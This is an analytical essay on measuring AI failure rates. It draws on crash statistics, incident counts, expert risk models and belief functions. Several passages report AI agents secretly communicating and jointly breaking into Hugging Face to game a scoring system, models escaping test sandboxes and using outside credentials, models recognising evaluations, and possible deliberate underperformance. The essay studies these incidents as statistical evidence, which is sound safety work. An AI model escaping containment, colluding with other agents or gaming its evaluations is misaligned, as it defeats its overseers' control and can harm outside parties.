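### Recognising a test, and what the sample can't contain

Replayed conversations consist of real users' messages, so they should give a model little sign that it is being tested. The researchers checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each conversation and classified it as a test or a real conversation. Other monitors searched the model's reasoning for remarks that it was undergoing an alignment evaluation, and for any reasoning about how its conduct would be checked or scored.

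| GPT-5.2 | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy judges it to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests |
| Reasoning considers how it will be checked or scored | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The 5.38% are false alarms, mostly in conversations with users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments. The figures for real conversations fill part of a gap in the evidence on test recognition, because they show how often a model voices suspicion when nobody is testing it, which for GPT-5.2 is about once in 5,500 answers. The match between real and simulated conversations may not hold for later models, which UK AISI found to be better at recognising tests. The figures also don't count suspicion that a model leaves out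 of its reasoning.

Sampling real use is unlikely to reveal failures that are very rare relative to the sample size. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

The detection threshold is higher for unknown kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 real conversations. A kind that occurs once in 35,000 conversations would be expected 20 times, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If there are up to ten such kinds, the chance of missing any is at most 5%. The audit found no new kind in GPT-5.4's conversations, so the researchers could exclude new kinds more common than one in 35,000, provided that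 their assumption holds. At a service with 100 million answers a day, a behaviour just below that threshold would still occur nearly 2,900 times daily.

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, when ChatGPT ran on much older models. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts picked the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These forecasts are rough, but people outside the company can make them.

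### Driverless cars and the distance they drive

OpenAI could calculate rates because it knew how many conversations it had sampled. For driverless cars, exposure is even simpler to measure, as the distance driven. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It publishes their crash rates per million miles alongside estimates for human drivers in the same areas.

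The company's percentages imply the number of crashes in each group. The intervals in the table use the exact Poisson method that Waymo names. This method applies the logic of the Clopper–Pearson interval to a count of events over a distance.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles (95% interval) | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 |
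| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 (0.002–0.03) | 0.21 |

For serious crashes, the upper limit is about fourteen times the lower limit but only about a sixth of the human rate. Three crashes are enough for this comparison because human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

Individual cities have less data. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, because it had none there. At the human rate, its cars would have had about ten in Los Angeles, 3.6 in Austin and 1.9 in Atlanta. Human drivers would have a 15% chance of driving Waymo's 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a serious crash, and the upper limit of the exact confidence interval for Waymo's rate there is 0.43 per million miles, about twice the human rate of 0.22. In Austin the upper limit is about equal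 to the human rate. Of the three, only the Los Angeles record is long enough to show an improvement by itself. Head-on collisions with an airbag deployment are also too rare to judge. Waymo's cars were in nine, and at the human rate they would have been in 13.

Waymo's table combines deaths with serious injuries, so it gives no separate death rate. The total distance driven is also less than the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, so even a record without any deaths would be slightly too short to show that the cars' death rate is no higher than the national average.

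These intervals cover only chance variation in the number of Waymo's crashes, but the human rates also depend on choices about what to count. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate for injuries on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74% instead of 82%. The human rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because many crashes involve two or more vehicles. A fleet's record counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so comparing it with the 1.9 would make the fleet look about 1.7 times worse than it is.

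The rates also hold only for the conditions in which the cars drove. Those cities have hardly any snow, and Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped. Because the figures are averages over successive software versions, a fault in the newest version could take a long time to show up in the total.

Crash counts give a failure rate only when the mileage is also known. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from an American research institute funded by car insurers, describes an independent review of 736 public-road crashes. The researchers judged that 159 were serious enough for a police report, of which 89 involved Waymo, 50 involved its rival Cruise, and 20 involved Zoox and other companies. Only Waymo's mileage was available, so nobody could calculate a rate for Cruise. Waymo's cars had 64 of their 89 crashes while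 driving without a human, in about 50 million miles, or about 1.3 per million miles.

### Incidents without a count of uses

Most AI systems are in Cruise's position. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that public collections of AI incidents can't give failure rates because nobody knows how often people use the systems. The number of reports depends on three things:

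$$\text{reports} = \text{uses} \times \text{failure rate} \times \text{share of failures reported}$$

The number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use the systems and how many failures they report, as well as on the failure rate. Suppose a database contains 40 incidents of a certain kind one year and 80 the next. If use and the share of failures reported stayed the same, the failure rate doubled. If use tripled and the share reported stayed the same, the failure rate fell by a third. If use stayed the same but press coverage led twice as many victims to report failures, the failure rate may not have changed.

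Estimating a failure rate from incident reports requires both the number of uses and the share of failures that get reported. Five genuine reports from a million tasks would suggest a failure rate of probably around one in 200,000 or higher. If only one failure in 50 leads to a report, the rate would be about one in 4,000. Neither number is available for the deletion of PocketOS's database. The public knows of the case because the founder described it, but not how many other companies gave the same agent access to a live database that month or how many didn't disclose a loss.

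It can also be unclear what to count. Santoro lists three possibilities for AI in hospitals: every output of the model, every decision in which a clinician responds to a recommendation, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. If a hospital has 1,000 patient stays, each involving 300 outputs and five such decisions, and AI errors harm ten patients, the failure rate is 1% per stay, 0.2% per decision and one in 30,000 per output. All three are correct, and a supplier would probably prefer to quote the last one. Hospitals could count the decisions if their record systems marked them, but most systems don't.

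### Seven hundred agents and one break-in

Incidents can be evidence even when they don't provide a failure rate. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those later took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They were still trying to get a passing score, and the break-in seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

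Of the 1,200 agents, 58% joined the attack. The 95% interval of 55% to 61% assumes that the agents were independent trials, but they read one another's messages, shared results and handed out work. METR looked at 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received assignments that came, directly or through others, from a single coordinating agent. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it. The 1,200 agents are therefore closer to a single trial for estimating how often such an attack happens.

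The percentage here also depends on the denominator. The 700 agents were 58% of those that communicated, but 3.5% of all the agents if OpenAI launched 20,000, and 1.4% if it launched 50,000. These percentages all describe the same event, and none of them predicts what will happen in the next test.

If agents can pass on what they find, each agent's own chance of failing goes up. By contrast, when copies of a model fail together only because they share a weakness, the expected number of failures stays the same and only its spread grows. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way to break in. In isolation, about one agent would do so on average. If the agents can tell each other, and nine in ten join in whenever at least one finds a way, the average rises to about 750, because there is a 70% chance that at least one does. Testing single agents would measure the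 one in 1,000 chance correctly but miss this increase. Replaying conversations one at a time would miss it too.

METR's evidence does not show how large this effect was. The agents also had similar tasks and ran on a small number of models, so some might have attacked without any contact. Separating the effect of contact from that of similar tasks and models would require a comparable group of agents that could not communicate, but METR had data only on agents that had used the message channel. METR also did not investigate whether the episode was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI has disclosed that agents used unsanctioned channels in training from May onwards, so the July case was not the first contact of this kind, but METR did not count the others. The case shows that agents a developer believes to be isolated can influence one another, so multiplying their separate failure rates can give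 a badly wrong estimate of how likely they are to fail together. It does not show how often this happens.

### One faulty test environment, several companies

Another set of incidents that year had a common cause outside the models. Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, supplies simulated environments to several AI developers. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that one scenario used a fictional company whose name matched a real website, and that the test machines had internet access they were not supposed to have. A few models acted against the real site. The problem affected several customers, and Irregular says their later public statements describe the same underlying issue, not separate incidents. CyberScoop reports that the affected tests involved models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

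The supplier's account suggests that one mistake reached several companies at once, which is a common cause in the terms of the beta-factor model. Counting each company's announcement as a separate failure could therefore give the false impression that the problem was widespread and that each company had made its own mistake. The common cause affects the evidence as well as the systems, so test results from two developers that share a supplier are not independent.

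It is not quite clear how many causes there were. Irregular traces the shared issue to a single scenario. In its first disclosure in July, Anthropic described three incidents in its own tests, each in a different scenario and all with an unintended internet connection. If both accounts are right, Anthropic's cases had the open connection in common, not the scenario.

Incidents that happen close together don't always share a cause. ComplexDiscovery compared disclosures, all made within three weeks, about models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI. Misconfigured environments had exposed Anthropic's and Meta's models to the internet, Moonshot's model had used a list of permitted websites that was too broad, and OpenAI's agents had broken out of an environment meant to contain them. SC Media also warns against treating the supplier's fault and the July break-in as a single incident.

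Anthropic's search for test runs in which a model had reached real systems shows how hard it is to turn such cases into a rate. It first reviewed 141,006 runs and found six cases, or about one in 23,500. In August it discovered that the search had missed a set of runs with internet access, which contained a seventh case. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others of similar severity, so the rate was seven in 481 million, or about one in 69 million. This rate is about 2,900 times lower than the first, although almost the same cases were counted, mainly because the scan included a huge number of transcripts in which nothing of the kind could have happened. Four of the seven runs were also repetitions of one exercise that attacked the same target, so the seven are not independent events.

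Irregular's own figure is fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. None of these numbers is the chance that a model misuses an open connection, because nobody has published how many runs had one. The probability of an incident is a product:

$$P(\text{incident}) = P(\text{open connection}) \times P(\text{harmful action} \mid \text{open connection})$$

Replaying an incident can help estimate the second factor. Anthropic rebuilt parts of its cases as simulations, and in one exercise Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to real systems because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Even if the rates were exact, they would apply only to a model already in that situation.

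A few cases can still refute a very low estimate. If a developer had claimed that its models would reach outside systems in one test run in a billion, the chance of seeing even one case in 141,006 runs would have been about one in 7,000. The developer would have to give up the claim, the assumption that the runs were independent, or the assumption that the environment was sealed, which was the one that proved false in Anthropic's case.

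Suppliers could provide the missing count of runs that had an open network connection. SC Media recommends that they keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the environment and the network access actually in force, so that customers can find out whether a fault discovered later affected their own tests. The same records would provide the count, and the number of incidents could then be divided by it.

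## Expert judgement and quantitative risk models

Some of the most serious harms that people fear from AI have never occurred, so there are no incidents to count. Nuclear engineers had the same problem in the early 1970s, when no accident at an American commercial reactor had yet harmed the public. For the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400), a team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology split a possible catastrophe into smaller events, such as a pipe breaking or a pump failing to start. They estimated the probability of each event from records or by asking engineers, then combined the probabilities with fault trees and with event trees, which branch forwards from an initial fault. They put the probability of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

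In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis examined the Reactor Safety Study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that the error bounds were greatly understated. One reason was the treatment of dependent failures. When the study team, led by Norman Rasmussen, did not know how often two components would fail together, it often took the geometric mean of the lowest and highest plausible values. For example, if two safeguards each fail to respond to 1% of commands, the probability that both fail on the same command is 0.01% if the failures are independent and 1% if they always coincide. The geometric mean is 0.1%. Lewis's group found this procedure arbitrary, because nothing about the equipment makes the geometric mean more likely than any other value in the range.

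Part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in March 1979, when American commercial reactors had operated for a total of 400 to 500 years. If the estimated rate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years had been right, the chance of a melt by then would have been about 2%. At ten times that rate, it would have been about 20%. One accident is not enough to determine the true rate, but it is more consistent with the wider bounds that Lewis's group had called for than with the original estimate.

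### From expert guesses to an interval

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt this approach to the misuse of AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack. They describe each scenario by its attacker, its target and its method, and calculate the loss as a product:

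$$\text{yearly loss} = \text{groups} \times \text{attempts per group} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

In one scenario, criminal groups of about ten people use ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, against firms with 75 to 250 employees. The researchers start with a baseline in which AI gives the attackers no real help. They assume that 10 groups each make 200 attempts per year, with a 6.4% chance of success per attempt and about $0.8 million in damage per success, which gives a yearly loss of $102 million.

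These inputs are partly guesses. The researchers get the 10 groups by assuming that 700 crews rent ransomware from its makers, then estimating what share of them are large enough, attack firms of this size, both steal and encrypt data, and break in through software flaws. The 200 attempts are a compromise between three rough calculations that gave 150, 350 and 400. The researchers therefore give each input a most likely value and a range, such as 1 to 40 for the number of groups.

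To estimate an attack's chance of success, they split it into steps based on MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' actions, such as gaining access, moving through the network and copying data out. The attack fails if any step fails. Each step's probability assumes that the previous step succeeded, so the probabilities can be multiplied even if the steps are dependent.

Experts then estimate how AI changes each input. Nobody has data that link a model's test scores to crime, so the researchers describe a benchmark task and ask what the input's value would be if that task were the hardest one the attackers' AI could solve. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert. For each estimate, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between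 those values. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again.

The researchers fit a beta distribution to each answer about a probability. For quantities without a natural ceiling, such as the number of groups, they use a stretched version whose average is

$$\frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where $a$ is the lowest possible value, $m$ the most likely and $b$ the highest. If the lowest is 1, the most likely 10 and the highest 70, the average is 18.5. A computer then draws a value for every input, multiplies them, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results gives the interval.

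The table shows results for the ransomware scenario. "AI of 2025" means the best AI available in October 2025, and "benchmarks solved" means an AI that can do every task in the two benchmarks the researchers used. Each cell gives the most likely value, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

| | AI of 2025 | Benchmarks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
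| Chance of success | 1.6% (0.4%–15%) | 4.4% (1.3%–18%) |
| Yearly loss | $103 million ($8.8 million–$1.75 billion) | $196 million ($30 million–$2.9 billion) |

For the AI of 2025, the top of the range for the yearly loss is about 200 times the bottom. This range covers only uncertainty about the average yearly loss, so the loss in any one year could fall outside it, for example if a single attack did exceptional damage. Murray and colleagues warn that experts are bad at judging such extremes and recommend modelling them separately.

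Multiplying the most likely values published for the individual steps does not reproduce the published result. For the AI of 2025, the product is a success rate of about 4% or 11%, depending on whether getting the victim to pay counts as a step, whereas the most likely result of the simulation is 1.6%. When the inputs are skewed, the most likely value of a product generally differs from the product of the most likely values.

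### Who the experts were

The estimates in the table come from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five invented cybersecurity experts. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. Human experts had also estimated the ransomware scenario, but the researchers used the model because human estimates for all nine scenarios would have taken too long.

The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of how much AI would increase total risk were much higher than the model's, in places over ten times as high, and their results had a longer upper tail. If the human experts are right, the published losses are too low. The model's answers in its five expert roles also varied less than the human experts' answers. A single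 model probably can't reproduce the range of views among five people, though the closer agreement might be real.

The shape of the model's ranges also affected the results. In two of the nine scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The model's written reasons included the possibility that AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers, but the researchers also found a statistical cause. Some baseline ranges had a long upper tail, and the model often replaced them with narrower, more symmetric ones, which lowered the average even when the central estimate hardly changed.

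Human experts also made mistakes. One gave a value for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. An expert who disagrees with the rest of the group should normally be less certain, so the researchers compared the width of each expert's ranges with the distance of their best guesses from the group average. The correlation averaged 0.38, but was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another. The correlation measures whether experts take disagreement into account, not whether they are right, since the whole group could be wrong. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that an expert may also overestimate the probability of a failure that has recently been in the news.

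Some evidence suggests that expert review catches gross errors. Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. The test involved only one person, in a field with plenty of data. Such a check is harder to imagine for a harm that nobody has seen.

### How assuming independence narrows the interval

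The simulation can understate the uncertainty if it treats the experts' errors as unrelated. Suppose an attack has four steps that must all succeed, and the best guess for each is a 50% chance of success, with a 90% range from 14% to 86% (a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 2). If the uncertainties are independent, a step that is easier than expected tends to offset one that is harder, and the 90% range for the whole attack runs from about 0.4% to 19%, with an average of 6.3%.

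But the uncertainty about all four steps may come from a single unknown, such as how capable the attackers' AI is. In the extreme case, the four probabilities are equal and only their common value is unknown. The range then runs from 0.03% to 56%, and the average is 14%. The experts' answers about each step are the same in both cases, but assuming independence makes the range much narrower and cuts the estimated risk by more than half. The same effect occurs when two safeguards share an unknown failure rate.

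Murray and colleagues partly account for dependence between the estimates for different steps by taking all the values in a simulated run from one expert. Suppose one expert gives each of four steps a 20% chance of success and another gives each step 80%. Keeping their answers separate gives an overall success rate of either 0.16% or 41%, with an average of about 21%, whereas picking an expert at random for each step would give an average of 6.3%. However, the researchers still draw each of an expert's values separately, so the resulting range is too narrow when that expert is unsure how capable the AI is.

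They also leave out the link between success and the number of attackers, although more criminals would presumably try an attack that works. Suppose it is equally likely that there are 5 groups, each with a 1% chance of success, or 50 groups, each with a 10% chance. If each group tries once, the average number of successes is about 2.5. Multiplying the average number of groups by the average chance of success gives only about 1.5.

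Modelling every correlation between a risk model's inputs takes many estimates. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, point out that ten inputs have 45 pairwise correlations. Most current models set these correlations to zero. Jackson and colleagues accept that this is rarely justified, since an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. But experts would have to guess the correlations too, and they warn that the uncertainty in those guesses might defeat the purpose of including them.

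The warning is reasonable, but it doesn't justify assuming independence, which means setting all 45 correlations to zero and treating them as known. A wider interval may be the correct one. Instead of guessing 45 correlations separately, an analyst could assume that all ten inputs depend on one shared factor, such as the AI's capability, and estimate ten links to it. Or the analyst could run the model once with independent inputs and once with fully dependent ones, as in the four-step example, and publish both results. If both lead to the same decision, the correlations don't matter for it.

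The estimates for all nine scenarios depend on benchmark scores, so they could share one error. A model may score below its real ability because the testers did not try hard enough or because the model deliberately underperformed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that all the estimates would then be too low, and expect that this possibility would outweigh every other uncertainty if they included it.

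### Bayesian networks and bands

An earlier proposal by Jackson and other colleagues models the dependence directly, using a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that AI-enabled cyberattacks will cross a threshold that should trigger a response, such as a pause in deployment or an audit. In the four-step example, the network would have an arrow from the AI's capability to each step, and it would produce the wider range. The network can also include defences, whereas Murray and colleagues' cyber models leave out how defenders would respond.

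The workshop paper lists drawbacks of Bayesian networks. Their arrows can't form a loop, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders adapting to each other. The number of probabilities to estimate also grows quickly with the number of conditions an event depends on. With ten yes-or-no conditions, the event's table needs 1,024 entries, one for each combination. Murray and colleagues also draw their models as Bayesian networks, but they avoid the large tables by making each step depend only on the previous step and a benchmark score.

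Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting probabilistic risk assessment for AI*, avoid exact probabilities. They ask assessors to place the likelihood and the severity of a harm in broad bands, which they combine into one of ten risk levels. As Murray and colleagues describe it, the likelihood comes from a short chain:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

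Probability bands suit experts who feel able to choose between one in 100 and one in 10,000 but not between 2% and 3%. However, the uncertainty grows when bands are multiplied. If three factors each lie between 1% and 10%, their product lies between one in a million and one in 1,000, a range too wide for a single tenfold band. An assessor who assigns the result to one band is therefore making a further judgement about where in that range it lies. Bands also can't be added, so a table that rates ten scenarios separately in the same tenfold band won't show that together they may belong in the next band up.

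The two methods differ less in precision than they appear to, because the range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion would span more than two tenfold bands. The numerical method has the advantage that other people can change one input and recalculate the result.

Workshop participants thought the field should build several models with different assumptions and compare them, as weather forecasters do. Two models might give different estimates of yearly damage but the same answer about which of three protective measures would reduce it most, and a decision-maker might need only that answer. Such agreement is weaker evidence if the models rely on the same benchmarks or experts, because they can then share an error.

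### Do rough numbers help?

Supporters of quantification argue that vague predictions can't be shown to be wrong. A company's prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cyberattacks is compatible with almost any outcome. If the company instead predicted a tenfold increase in damages and nothing close to that happened, Murray and colleagues would want someone to review the risk model. People can also use numerical estimates to compare AI with other dangers and to see which input they disagree about.

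The ransomware model did allow a check of this kind. It implies ransom payments of about $20 million a year to 100 criminals. The researchers think roughly 3,000 people are in the business, which would bring the total to $600 million. The analysis firm Chainalysis put all ransom payments in 2024 at $813 million. The match is encouraging, but the scaling assumes that all the criminals earn about the same. The check also covers only ransoms, which are a fifth of the estimated damage, and not the victims' cost of recovery, which makes up the rest.

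The check concerns the baseline. The estimate of what AI adds is much harder to refute, because an observed loss of $50 million or $1 billion would fit the published range equally well. AI models and criminal methods also change at the same time, so even a clear rise in attacks would be hard to attribute to a particular level of AI ability. For now, the argument that numbers can be tested applies better to individual inputs, such as how often attackers get into a network, than to the total.

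Critics object that such numbers lend false authority to guesses, and the Reactor Safety Study is their best example. Its uncertainty ranges were too narrow, and many readers saw only the executive summary's comparison of reactor accidents with dangers such as falling meteorites. Much of the public debate relied on that summary rather than on the long technical appendices. Lewis's group said that the summary described the study poorly and that people had misused it. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

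Khlaaf also objects to applying the nuclear methods to AI because they were built for hardware that fails at random. Workshop participants warned that adding parts to a model can make it seem more accurate even when each part is another poorly supported guess. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but people can easily quote a dollar figure without that advice.

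Descriptions in words can also seem more authoritative than they are. "Low risk" in a company's report may rest on the same guesses as a number, and readers can't tell from it whether the company means one in 100 or one in a million. Lewis's group found fault trees and event trees sound and recommended that regulators use them more widely, but warned against relying on the totals.

Participants in the workshop observed that models built from selected scenarios are essentially lower bounds, because they leave out all other scenarios. Such a model can support the conclusion that a risk is too high, but it cannot show that the total risk is acceptably low. If the nine cyber scenarios alone exceed what a regulator will tolerate, the total will still be too high after the missing ones are added. The critics' objection is therefore much stronger against a claim of safety than against a warning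 or a ranking of which defence to improve first.

### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn, who also co-wrote the workshop paper with Murray and Wisakanto, argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) that a single probability is the wrong measure when ignorance is the main source of uncertainty. Lohn's example is someone who must estimate the chance of rolling a star on a six-sided die after seeing only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

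Lohn gives three answers. One side certainly has a star, so the evidence for a star supports a value of 1/6, or 17%. Lohn calls this Belief. Two sides certainly have no star, so at most four could have one. The Plausibility of a star is therefore 4/6, or 67%. One in three of the visible sides has a star, so someone who assumes that the hidden sides are similar would put the probability at 1/3, or 33%. The measures come from Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics for combining incomplete evidence. If $C$ is the weight of evidence for an event, $N$ the weight against it and $I$ the weight left to ignorance, then $C + N + I = 1$ and

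$$\text{Belief} = C, \qquad \text{Plausibility} = 1 - N, \qquad p = \frac{C}{C+N}$$

For the die, $C$ is 1/6, $N$ is 2/6 and $I$ is 3/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is the ignorance, and it would disappear if the person saw the remaining sides.

A Bayesian would reply that probability can describe this situation perfectly well if it is applied to the die's unknown make-up. With a uniform prior for the share of sides that have stars, seeing one star on three sides gives each hidden side a 2/5 chance of a star. The possible make-ups of the die then have these probabilities:

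| Stars on the die | Chance of rolling a star | Probability of this make-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 29% |
| 2 | 33% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 26% |
| 4 | 67% | 11% |

This is a probability of frequency in Kaplan and Garrick's sense. Its lowest and highest values are Lohn's Belief and Plausibility, but it also gives the probability of each value between them. The overall chance of a star on the next roll is 11/30, or about 37%.

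Lohn objects that a distribution imposes a structure that the evidence rarely justifies. The die example supports this objection. Someone who gives each hidden side an independent 50% chance of a star gets 5/12, or 42%, instead of 37%. Lohn's own formula gives 33%, although a footnote in the brief describes ignorance as effectively a 50% prior. If a ticket that pays $1 for a star costs 40 cents, buying it is worthwhile under the 42% estimate but not under the other two, so the decision depends on an assumption about the hidden sides.

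Belief and Plausibility make this dependence visible, but they aren't enough to decide whether to buy the ticket. That decision requires either a probability or a rule, such as preparing for the worst plausible case. The two approaches seem compatible here because an analyst can report the range from 17% to 67% along with any central estimate and the assumption behind it.

The approach has more trouble combining experts' views. Suppose one expert is 15% confident in a catastrophe and another is 20% confident. If each expert assigns the remaining confidence to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because both add evidence for a catastrophe and neither adds any against it. If they instead assign it to there being no catastrophe, Dempster's rule, which is the standard one, gives a Belief of 4.2%. Yager's rule treats the conflict between the experts as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and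 a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that the variety of rules and their sometimes paradoxical results are an important shortcoming.

Ordinary probability has a version of the same problem. The 4.2% is also the Bayesian answer if both experts have independent evidence and started from even odds, because each expert's evidence then counts against a catastrophe. But if both had started from a probability of 1%, their evidence would have raised it, and combining that evidence would give about 81%. If they had read the same articles and judged them differently, the sensible answer would be between 15% and 20%. The analyst can't distinguish these cases from the two percentages alone, and so has to ask what evidence each expert used and what each would have said without it.

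### Experts who disagree by a factor of 250

Experts can differ widely in their estimates of the probability that AI will cause extinction. In one study that Lohn cites, a group of "skeptics" put the probability by 2100 at 0.1%, and a "concerned" group put it at 25%. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave a median of 0.38% in a separate estimate.

The concerned group was impressed by the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones extinct, and was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The skeptics doubted such arguments and thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. Lohn shows that the groups could still agree on the strength of the evidence for extinction. If both give it a Belief of 0.05%, the skeptics' estimate follows from assigning about 50% to evidence against extinction, and the concerned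 group's follows from assigning only 0.15% to it and nearly everything else to ignorance. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked the groups about it. Lohn recommends asking experts how strong the evidence is for and against an event, as well as asking for its probability.

Averaging the two groups' answers removes this information, and the result depends on the kind of average. The arithmetic mean is about 12.6% and the geometric mean is about 1.6%, neither of which is close to either group's answer.

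The ordinary average is enough when a government considers both groups equally credible and has to decide today whether to pay for a precaution, because it gives the right expected loss. Suppose the precaution costs 5 units and would fully prevent a loss of 100. The expected loss without it is about 12.6 units, so the government should pay.

But the average doesn't show how much the government would gain by finding out which group is right. The precaution is worth its price if the concerned group is right, but not if the skeptics are, because the expected loss is then only 0.1 units. Knowing which group is right before deciding would cut the expected cost from 5 units to about 2.6, so research that could settle the question would be worth up to 2.4 units, almost half the price of the precaution. If all the experts had agreed on 12.6%, this research would be worth nothing, because it wouldn't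 change the decision.

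## How developers and regulators state failure probabilities

Most published failure rates for AI systems come from documents that developers write about their own products. A system card describes a new model and the tests its developer ran before release. In a risk report, a company argues that the risk from its models is acceptable. Anthropic publishes both, and in its documents from the second half of 2026 it states failure probabilities in forms ranging from percentages to words such as "unlikely".

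### The 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, Anthropic tested it in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment). According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the test included more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The article compares this rate with those of four earlier models but gives no intervals. The intervals below were calculated by assuming 1,800 independent scenarios for each model.

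| Model | Used credentials or files from outside | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 2.4%–4.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 2.5%–4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 4.1%–6.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 19%–23% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% | 37%–41% |

Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differ by three or four scenarios, and the interval for the difference runs from about 1.3 points in favour of Mythos 5.2 to 1 point against it. Pairing the results would not establish a difference, because even if Mythos 5.2 failed only in scenarios where Opus 5.5 also failed, a gap of this size would arise by chance between 12% and 25% of the time. The lead over Sonnet 5.5 is clearer, at 2 points with an interval from 0.7 to 3.3, and chance can't explain the fall from 21% or 39%.

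The scenarios may not be independent, though. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a similar Anthropic test, and Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) reports that its 1,700 or so scenarios came from only 26 sandboxes. With about 65 scenarios per sandbox, a correlation of just 0.05 between results from the same sandbox gives a design effect of about 4.2, which makes the test about as precise as one with 400 independent scenarios. If Anthropic built the Mythos 5.2 test in the same way, the intervals in the table should be about twice as wide. The improvement on Mythos 5.1 would still be clear, but the lead over Sonnet 5.5 would be uncertain unless both models were tested in the same sandboxes and pairing recovered some of the precision.

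In Siren, the failure rate also depends heavily on how failure is defined. Recent Claude models looked outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. In 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, they used what they found in ways that no reasonable reading of the scenario allows, which Anthropic calls misaligned use. A developer could truthfully report either range as the rate of sandbox violations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) gives the equivalent rate of misaligned use as 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

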